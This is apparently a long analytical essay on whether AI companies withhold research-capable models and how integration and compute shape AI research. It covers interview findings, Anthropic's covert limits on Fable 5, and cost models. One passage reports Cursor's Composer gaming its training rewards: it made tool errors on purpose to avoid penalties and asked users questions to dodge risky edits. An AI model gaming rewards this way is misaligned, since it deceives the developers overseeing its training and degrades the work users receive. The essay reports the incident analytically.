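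Companies will probably have more reason to withhold models as the models get better at research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may become reluctant to release models that substantially speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* raises the possibility that the public will never get some important systems.

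### What a company gives up by withholding a model

A company that keeps a model to itself loses the revenue from selling it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Fable 5, the public model in the Mythos class, cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. While Anthropic held Fable 5 back, customers who would have paid the higher price could only buy the cheaper model or go to a competitor.

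Internal use also takes up compute that could serve customers. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day, based on list prices. That is roughly the most it could have earned by selling the same capacity, and it would have earned less if customers did not want all of it.

A company may still gain more by using its compute for research than by selling it. One researcher told an interviewer in 2025 that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose out by selling that compute for less than $1 million. OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers have plenty of uses for compute. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute used on them in one class of training experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI found that about 85 per cent of the freed compute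 went to other models.

The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what competitors are selling. If another company already offers an equally good model, outsiders can use that one, and a company that withholds its own loses customers without protecting much of a lead. A company that is clearly ahead has more to protect, but it also gives up more revenue by waiting because it could charge more for its model.

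### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One question was whether organisations would release AI systems that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal.

Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from relevant workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten came through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Because the sample was small and not random, the counts are a better guide to the arguments in circulation than to the views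 of the whole field.

Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer about release, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer. Three of those six thought release would vary by company. Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

Participants in 12 interviews expected secrecy because a company would not want to speed up its competitors, which was the most common reason given. Participants in 10 interviews cited limited compute, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Six participants cited security and the wish to stop capabilities from spreading. Some thought companies would not trust others to use the technology responsibly, and others pointed out that outsiders can copy a public model's abilities by training on its outputs.

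On the other side, ten participants mentioned financial pressure. A startup founder said people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies must raise billions of dollars every year and show investors that revenue is growing. Seven thought governments might prevent companies from keeping such models to themselves. Six pointed to differences in business model and culture, and four to the value of specialised uses. One researcher at a frontier company said AI companies know far less about every other field than their customers do, so they have a strong incentive to trade. Three doubted companies could keep a lead even if they tried, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other groups make the same discoveries.

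These numbers count the interviews in which a reason came up. A participant could mention reasons on both sides, so the counts of 12 for competitive advantage and 10 for financial pressure do not mean that participants found the first argument stronger.

### Seventeen of 25 and ten of 20

According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants (68 per cent) expected AI systems with advanced coding or research capabilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments. This is higher than the figure from the answers on release, which was 50 per cent of those who gave a clear answer, or 40 per cent of all participants.

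Field and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the wording could explain part of it. Someone who expects companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best for themselves could agree that advanced systems will be "increasingly" reserved, and still be counted as giving a qualified answer on release. The summary also includes systems reserved for governments. The qualified answers can't account for the whole difference, because adding all six to the ten gives only 16. At least one of the 17 must have expected public release or given no clear answer to the question about it.

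The method of counting may have contributed to the gap between the two figures. Field identified the recurring themes himself after conducting the interviews. For the figures on release, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to Claude, which assigned each participant a single overall position. The lower figure is the better guide to whether companies will release research-capable models. The higher one shows how many participants expected at least some movement towards secrecy.

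### The divide between companies and universities

Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Field and colleagues did not report a similar divide over whether companies would release their models.

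Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers said that they had seen progress first-hand, including some that critics had called impossible, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. People who believe strongly in rapid progress also often leave universities to join frontier companies, which creates a selection effect. Some sceptics added that these companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate.

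Automation has since advanced roughly as the company researchers described, from coding towards whole research tasks. Whether progress will become explosive is still open. The divide matters for decentralised research because academics who do not expect research-capable models to be very valuable have little reason to prepare for losing access to them.

### How long companies have kept models internal

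OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal period has shortened, but they note that OpenAI's staff may have had GPT-5 for longer than the testers did. The two figures measure different things, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

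Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour to reduce the risk that it would damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model but gave access only to selected partners. The public could not use any model of this class until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff got access to Mythos.

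The delay is even longer if Fable, which has restrictions that Mythos lacks, is not counted. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the forecasting blog AI Futures Notes, counted four months and still regarded Mythos as unreleased. The post argues that companies should release models capable of automating AI research before using them to automate their own. This would reduce *d*, the length of the private period, to zero.

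Dates are harder to find for other models. OpenAI's records show training experiments with Astra models by 20 July 2026, weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out in September. But these experiments were part of the model's development, and most of the ones before 7 August tested security improvements, so they do not show that researchers were using Astra as a tool. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. They recommend that companies disclose how much of their internal inference goes to these models and how the models' abilities differ from those of public ones. They acknowledge that news of a large shift of compute to internal use could push competitors to do the same.

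The same delay also puts a group further behind when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving twice as fast in 2026 as in the year before. At that pace, a group that waits six weeks for a model falls as far behind as it would have in twelve weeks a year earlier.

### Release to selected users

Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview for their research, but its partners could use it only for cybersecurity under their terms. These partners were organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. Even one with a strong AI research team would have had to use an older model for research.

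In June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two versions that share the same base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is on general sale. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, and only selected partners can use it. By early June Anthropic had expanded its group of trusted partners to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and gave vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences access to Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

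These events fit the six qualified answers in Field and colleagues' interviews better than they fit a simple prediction of secrecy or release. Some participants had expected companies to sell weakened versions and keep the full capabilities for themselves. One thought a company would not release its base model and would instead train smaller, cheaper models on its outputs. Fable is a different kind of weakened version, because it has the same base model as Mythos and differs in what its safeguards allow.

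Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because attackers could have used it to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This is closer to the security argument that six participants made than to the reason participants mentioned most often, which was keeping a research tool from competitors. The effect on other AI researchers was still much the same, because they could not use the model.

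Financial pressure pushed toward wider access, as ten participants had expected. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic offered a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. The release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public, though the timing does not prove that investors were the reason. In September Anthropic kept the base price the same but cut by 75 per cent the charge for having the model reread information it had already processed, which helps outside groups that run agents for long periods.

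In 2026 the US government delayed or restricted the release of Fable and GPT-5.6, although the seven participants had thought governments might stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves.

Selective release can also give a company an advantage in other sciences. According to eWeek, Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold. Fable passes many biology questions to a less capable model, and Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research. The company has announced a programme to extend access to verified researchers.

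### Limits on using Claude for AI research

Anthropic has also restricted help with AI research in particular. The system card released with Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier language-model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Users saw a notice when Fable passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model, but not when it weakened its help with AI development.

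Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This figure is a poor measure of the limits' effect on research, because very few customers build large models, and a limit that affects only them will always affect a small share of requests.

Hidden limits damage research more than open refusals do. A group that is refused can switch to another model, but a group that unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that its own idea does not work. Willison (2026) drew attention to this concealment in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and many researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models without being told.

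Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected to the limits themselves. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while preventing others from doing the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Neyshabur of Mirendil, who had argued for months that companies would move in this direction, said that concentrating such capabilities slows science.

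Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid accelerating the groups most willing to break its rules. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but did not remove them.

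Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a support page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, describes the later rules. Requests for a "narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" go to Claude Opus 5 instead, and the user sees a notice. These tasks include writing software that spreads training across many chips, designing AI chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Customers who connect their own software to Claude must set up this switch themselves. Otherwise the request stops, which could interrupt an agent working unattended.

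Most small-scale research by outsiders should not be affected. Training a small model on a single GPU, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, involves none of the listed tasks. A university group that wants to train a model across hundreds of chips is more likely to run into the limits, and would then have to work without the best available help.

False alarms could affect other groups. The safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document about large-scale training could in principle trigger a switch even if the user asked about something else. Anthropic said in September that false alarms in this category were among the rarest.

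### Contract terms against competing models

The filters enforce only part of a wider contractual ban. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 states that "using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service". OpenAI's terms of use and Google's Gemini API terms contained similar bans in 2025.

The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as competing. An academic group that uses Claude to analyse data or write code for a small experiment is hardly a competitor. A university that trains a general-purpose language model and gives it away is a less clear case, because people might use that model instead of a commercial one. A startup that uses rented agents to write the code for its own general-purpose model is probably violating the terms.

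Companies seldom need to go to court to enforce their terms of use, because they can cut off a customer's access, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI had its own models to use instead, but a startup that lost access might have to stop work until it found another supplier that would accept it.

In practice, many outside groups build AI systems with rented models, and the companies that supply them have not stopped this. But the terms still let a supplier act when a customer becomes a serious competitor, so a growing startup takes a risk by depending on that supplier.

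### Doing unpublished work on a rival's tool

A group that keeps to the terms also runs the risk that its supplier is working on the same problem. Two disputes in the autumn of 2026, which concerned mathematics and biology rather than AI research, showed how hard it is to settle suspicions about this.

Even before the disputes, some researchers worried that AI companies had an unfair advantage in mathematics. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, argued that their employees benefit from models that are not yet fully public. His main example was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 the month before, so someone outside the company might have made the same discovery.

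Alpöge was also involved in the first dispute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge.

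OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool for the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. Terence Tao described it in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). The proof shows that their line of research was productive, but it does not settle how OpenAI arrived at its method.

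The second dispute began when Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (October 2026) that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

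Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to the New York Times article "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (September 2026).

A supplier could publish a customer's idea in several ways. It might train a model on the customer's prompts, or its staff might read them. Someone might mention the work in conversation, which is closer to what Buckmaster alleges and could happen even if he had never used OpenAI's tool. The supplier might also make the discovery independently, especially if both groups are studying similar questions with similar data. Anthropic's statement addresses the first two possibilities, but customers cannot check such a statement because only the company has the records.

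Even a small leak is more serious when a company can run large numbers of agents. If a frontier company learns only that a certain problem is close to a solution, and can finish the work in a few days with thousands of agents, it may publish before the original group has written up its results. The company could also do this after having the idea on its own, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

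In AI research, the supplier of the model is always a potential competitor. A university group that asks Claude or GPT-6 to improve a new training method is describing that method to a company that could use it. Neither dispute proves that a company has taken a customer's idea this way, but a group with a valuable idea has to decide whether to trust its supplier's assurances. It can keep its prompts private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker than those of the companies it competes with.

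## Advantages of running the whole research process in one organisation

A frontier company can describe an unpublished idea to its own model without worrying about what a supplier will do with it. The company usually also controls the training code, the records of earlier experiments, the computing clusters and the products. Drexler expected automation to increase the advantage of such "integrated systems", though he does not explain how in section 34 of his report.

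When an agent at an integrated company proposes a change to the training code, it can look up whether anyone has tried the change before, test it on the company's cluster and read the logs. If the change leads to a better model, the company puts that model into its products, learns from customers where it still fails, and uses it to run the next research agents. A group that has only some of these resources must get the others from someone else.

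### From an idea to the main training run

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described part of such a process when it announced its model M2.7. A researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which searches the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. During the run, the agent reads logs, looks for faults, analyses the results and corrects the code. MiniMax says that this work could previously have required people from several teams, and that researchers now step in only for critical decisions. It estimates that M2.7 handles 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow.

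Some of the time saved comes from not waiting for colleagues. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers came to its teams' help sessions in 2026 because agents had become good at fixing problems with internal infrastructure, and that one team stopped holding the sessions.

An outside group can get the same kind of help with its own code, but it cannot search the company's records of earlier experiments. In the earlier example of changing the order of a model's training data, an agent inside the company can first check those records for similar attempts. If a similar order failed on a large model last year, the company can drop the idea or change it. An outside group that finds nothing in the literature may repeat the failure.

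The agent then writes the code and trains a few small models. An outside group can do this too, but it has to assemble its own training data, and a data order that helps with one collection of text may not help with another. It can run the larger tests only if a company or a public computing centre gives it time on a cluster.

If the gain persists, the company checks that the new order works alongside the other changes planned for its next main run, then adds it to that run. An outside group without its own main run has to stop here. It can't test the idea on an existing open-weight model either, because that model has already been through its first phase of training. It can publish the method, but a company that wants to use it will have to rebuild it in its own code.

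OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If an idea has to pass through six steps, and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, about 53 per cent of good ideas reach the final model. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent do. A company that runs all six steps can work on whichever is weakest, while an outside group can improve only the steps it carries out.

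Keeping records from every step also makes it easier to find weaknesses. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read each proposed change to its code. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic could run this test because it had both the code and records of those incidents.

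### Learning from use

An integrated company can also learn from the work its models do for customers. Drexler illustrates this with self-driving cars in section 16 of his report. If *N* cars share their experience, they can gather a given amount in 1/*N* of the time, so a thousand cars can gather in a day what one car would gather in almost three years. The developer can also spread the cost of training over all the cars. When one car makes a new kind of mistake, the developer can correct it in the rest.

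Drexler uses this argument to explain why AI systems will not learn separately, as people do. He doesn't apply it to competition between companies, but it implies that if ten companies each have a tenth of the agents and keep their records to themselves, each will need ten times as long to learn as much as a single company with all the agents.

For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject.

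According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar method in March 2026 for Composer, the model that runs its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that each cycle takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions. Cursor then turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version and releases it to users.

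The measured gains were modest. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it asked users questions to avoid making risky edits. Engineers had to notice both habits and change the rewards.

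The method needs a product that records users' reactions, a training system that can use them and a quick way to release the result. It also needs many users, because the rewards are noisy and Cursor wants to train each version on data from that same version. If Cursor could collect a large enough batch in an hour, a competitor with a hundredth of its traffic would need about four days.

Above that minimum, extra users probably matter less than Drexler's 1/*N* suggests. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many users make the average only ten times as precise. Smaller companies may also have unusual users. Jackson and colleagues want to adapt Composer to particular organisations and kinds of work, and a company that specialised in one of these could have better data on it than a larger competitor.

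The most relevant records for AI research are those of a company's own research agents. MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. For more than 100 rounds, M2.7 analysed records of its failures, changed the harness, reran the tests and kept or reversed the change. Its score on MiniMax's internal programming tests rose by 30 per cent. The records were used here to improve the harness, not the model's parameters. Anthropic used its researchers' sessions to test how well Claude chooses the next step, which is also different from training Claude on them. The public evidence for learning from customers is therefore stronger than the evidence for training models on a company's own research.

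Outsiders have found partial substitutes. *CODESKILL* (2026) trains a model to extract reusable advice from records of coding agents' work, some of them taken from a public collection. Training took about 230 hours on four H100 GPUs, which would cost less than $3,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes running early versions of the developers' model inside other companies' coding tools, including Claude Code, and training on the sessions.

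These methods supply realistic records of code, commands and errors. They are less useful for learning how customers respond, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of a coding session to simulate.

### Whether integration requires a single owner

Drexler claims that ownership, the integration of tools and the structure of research tasks are "only loosely coupled", which implies that separate organisations could build a closely integrated system together. Cursor built Composer this way before it had a large owner. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how another company, Fireworks, provided distributed infrastructure for the training. Cursor supplied the harness and its knowledge of how people used it.

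*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in tests when those models ran at their lower reasoning settings. Composer's fast version cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at the highest setting.

Such a product needs a close fit between model and harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) points out that the harness affects the records the model learns from, and proposes adapting both during training. Simplified research harnesses often lack features of commercial agents, such as long-term memory and the ability to start other agents. The method in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) lets a finished commercial agent take part in training through a precisely defined connection. If other developers adopt similar connections, the team that trains a model need not belong to the company that makes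 the agent.

Shared software already makes many such combinations possible. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) notes that the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex can use models that run on the user's own computer and supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. LinkedIn has built agents that write and improve machine-learning models on its existing training platform. According to *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), the agents can run on GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, so LinkedIn has automated much of this work without a frontier model or coding agent of its own.

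Companies can also integrate their systems closely and still publish parts of them. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba combined its models, chips, platforms and applications in one engineering system, but Alibaba has also released many of its Qwen models openly. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Moonshot published Mooncake, the system it uses to run models for customers.

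Close integration can keep a tool private even when its owner is willing to share it. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, found this with the engine that runs its models, the subject of an April 2025 statement listed in its *open infra index* (2025). DeepSeek had built the engine on vLLM, a free program, and wanted to give something back. But it had heavily customised an old version of vLLM for its own models and tied it to its internal tools for managing clusters, so it decided that releasing the whole engine was impractical. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* reports that DeepSeek planned to contribute design improvements and separate components instead.

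A company may also buy a tool that many others depend on. Neptune, a Polish startup, sold software for recording and comparing training runs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had been a customer for more than a year. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy Neptune and build the startup's tools "deep into our training stack".

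Neptune gave its other customers three months to leave before it would close its hosted service and delete any remaining data on 5 March 2026 (Neptune, 2025). It provided an export tool and guides for moving to at least six alternatives, and promised not to give customers' data to OpenAI. One alternative was Pluto, an open-source program from the startup Trainy. Trainy's *Pluto* says its customers panicked about losing years of experiment records and having to rewrite code to a tight deadline, though Trainy had an interest in stressing the danger. Neptune's customers lost time because of the purchase, but they could keep their records and continue their research with another tool.

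In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that Astral's staff would join the Codex team.

Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August for a reported $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Yu saw the deal as a step towards SpaceX controlling computing power, models and applications (2026, *SpaceX-Cursor acquisition closes the loop between AI compute, models and applications*).

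The purchase is weaker evidence against Drexler than it first appears. Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the companies could build together, but the model was released two days before Cursor announced that the purchase was complete. The companies had therefore cooperated closely while still separate. Cursor emphasised the benefit of access to SpaceX's GPUs, so a need for compute may explain the deal better than a need to fit tools together. Even so, a company that trains its main product with a partner's chips, data and methods has a lot to lose if the partner changes its terms, and selling itself to the partner removes that risk.

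These cases support Drexler's view that the structure of research tasks does not depend on ownership. Researchers still have to compare training runs whether Neptune is independent or part of OpenAI. But ownership and the integration of tools are more closely linked than his phrase suggests. Separate companies can build an integrated system, but a larger company may buy a tool or partner that becomes important enough. It is hard to judge how often this happens from a few well-known purchases, because partnerships that continue attract less attention.

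### Building an integrated system with agents

Agents may also make it cheaper for a newcomer to build its own integrated system. Writing the software used to take large teams of specialists. Over about two months, Xu, Chen and colleagues at Nvidia had agents write a complete software layer for deep learning, from the commands a programmer types down to GPU memory management (*VibeTensor*, 2026). The researchers set the goals but did not review each change. The core alone came to more than 63,000 lines.

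VibeTensor worked on small training tasks but was slow. Xu and colleagues attributed this partly to a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that were correct on their own combined into an inefficient whole. Some errors appeared only after many training steps, including one in which the program reused memory without clearing it. The software was an experiment and did not include a full system for training across many machines.

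*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtained much better results eight months later. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, worked on training frameworks, the programs that organise a model's training across chips. Most developers use a general framework such as Megatron-LM, which has to support many kinds of model and hardware. ForgeTrain's agents instead write a framework from scratch for one model and set of chips.

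The agents first run an established framework and record its results. Their own framework must reproduce these results bit for bit. They may then rearrange the calculations to make training faster, provided the model still learns equally well. They cannot edit the tests, and another agent checks their work for cheating. The new framework made better use of the chips than the established one in all seven combinations of model and hardware, by between 4.7 and 33.2 per cent. However, He and colleagues checked long training runs on only three models, the largest with one billion parameters.

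A newcomer with ForgeTrain could get an efficient framework without hiring a large engineering team. The newcomer would still depend on the established frameworks, because the agents need a trusted program to copy. ForgeTrain therefore favours decentralised development as long as companies and universities keep good frameworks public.

Large companies can use the same agents, and they save more money by doing so. If a new framework makes training 10 per cent faster, a $10 million run costs about $0.9 million less, and a $1 billion run costs about $91 million less. A newcomer may still gain more relative to its size, because a large company already has engineers who tune its software. ForgeTrain and VibeTensor show that agents can write this software, but neither tested whether a new company could use it to catch up.

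Agents cannot produce records of a company's past experiments or its customers' reactions the way they can write software. A newcomer can have its own experiment-tracking program in weeks, as Neptune's former customers did, but the program will be empty until the newcomer runs its own experiments. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, naming "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to self-improving AI. Both would also limit a newcomer that had copied all of a frontier company's software.

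## Compute and money

The compute bottleneck that Barnett named is now harder on newcomers, because they need chips, or the money to rent them, to run the agents that do much of the work as well as the experiments that have always required them. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" for its own progress and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

### What a researcher's agents cost

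In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is more than most universities pay a junior researcher. Agents for each of the heaviest tenth of users cost more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.75 million a year.

This spending is very recent, and the median rose more than fortyfold in under five months. Tunguz, an investor who wrote about OpenAI's figures, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. At that rate, a year of agents would have cost $3,500, which almost any department could afford.

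A university group of ten with $1 million a year for everything except salaries could not match OpenAI's median agent use, which would cost $1.5 million, not counting experiments. A single heavy user would also exceed the group's budget. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school. At OpenAI's rates, that sum would supply agents to 10,000 researchers at the median level of use or about 860 heavy users, with nothing left for their salaries.

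The daily figures are at list prices. OpenAI's own costs are probably much lower, and they have been falling (The Information, *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, June 2026). If running the agents cost OpenAI a third of the list price, its median researcher's agents would cost it $50,000 a year, while a university would still pay $150,000 for the same work.

Outside groups can still do useful work for far less money. Running Claude Opus 4.6 through all of PostTrainBench cost about as much in fees as OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. A group that picks its questions carefully and sends routine tasks to cheaper models doesn't need to match OpenAI's spending, though it will have trouble where the quantity of work matters.

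### When compute buys labour

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute of one frontier company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's.

A small model shows how this changes the gap between two groups. Suppose that a group's research output is the square root of its experiment compute times its labour:

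output = √(compute × labour)

Doubling both compute and labour doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent. If two groups have equal numbers of human staff but one has ten times the compute, that group's output is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The output gap is much smaller than the compute gap because both groups have the same amount of labour.

If agents do all the labour, and both groups spend the same share of their compute on running them, the two groups no longer have equal labour. The larger group has ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiments, so its output is √(10 × 10) = 10 times as large.

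However, more output may not bring proportionally more progress, because teams working in parallel will sometimes pursue the same idea, and finding it a second time adds little. If progress grows only as the square root of output, a tenfold gap in output becomes a 3.2-fold gap in progress. Automation still widens the gap in progress, because human teams duplicate one another's work too. Under the same rule, the 3.2-fold gap in output before automation was only a 1.8-fold gap in progress.

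| Larger group's advantage with ten times the compute | Equal human staff | Labour bought with compute |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicated effort | 3.2 | 10 |
| Progress is the square root of output | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Full automation squares the advantage in both rows. In a partly automated field, the advantage falls between the unautomated and fully automated figures. For example, if the smaller group's agents do as much work as its people, and the larger group's agents do ten times as much as its people, the larger group has 5.5 times the labour and, without duplication, 7.4 times the output.

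All this assumes that agents can do any task a person can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, AI can do a certain share of research tasks, people must do the rest, and a surplus of one kind of work makes up poorly for a shortage of another. The model's compute includes only the inference that runs automated researchers, not the compute used for experiments.

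Two hypothetical groups have equal staffs, but one group's agents supply ten times as much labour as its people, and the other's supply a hundred times as much. Under Tadepalli's formula and value for how well tasks replace one another, the second group gets only 1.3 times as much research done as the first if AI can do half the tasks, because its people are already the bottleneck. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the second group gets 6.2 times as much done.

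On this account, having many chips gives only a modest advantage in labour while people still do much of the work, and that advantage grows late in automation. A university could keep pace reasonably well through years of partial automation and then fall behind quickly, even if it changed nothing.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

The square-root formula fixes in advance how easily labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Economists have a more general one, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), that leaves this open:

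output = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When γ is one half, this is the square root used above. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers who are short of chips can compensate by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra thinking is of little use without the chips to test its results.

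How much extra labour helps depends heavily on σ. Suppose a group starts with one unit each of labour and experiment compute, with γ at one half, and its labour then grows a hundredfold while its compute stays the same. Its output rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, less than twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the work it wanted done. If wages double relative to the price of compute, such a company increases its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ, which means a sixfold increase at σ = 2.58 and no change at σ = 0.

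The first estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

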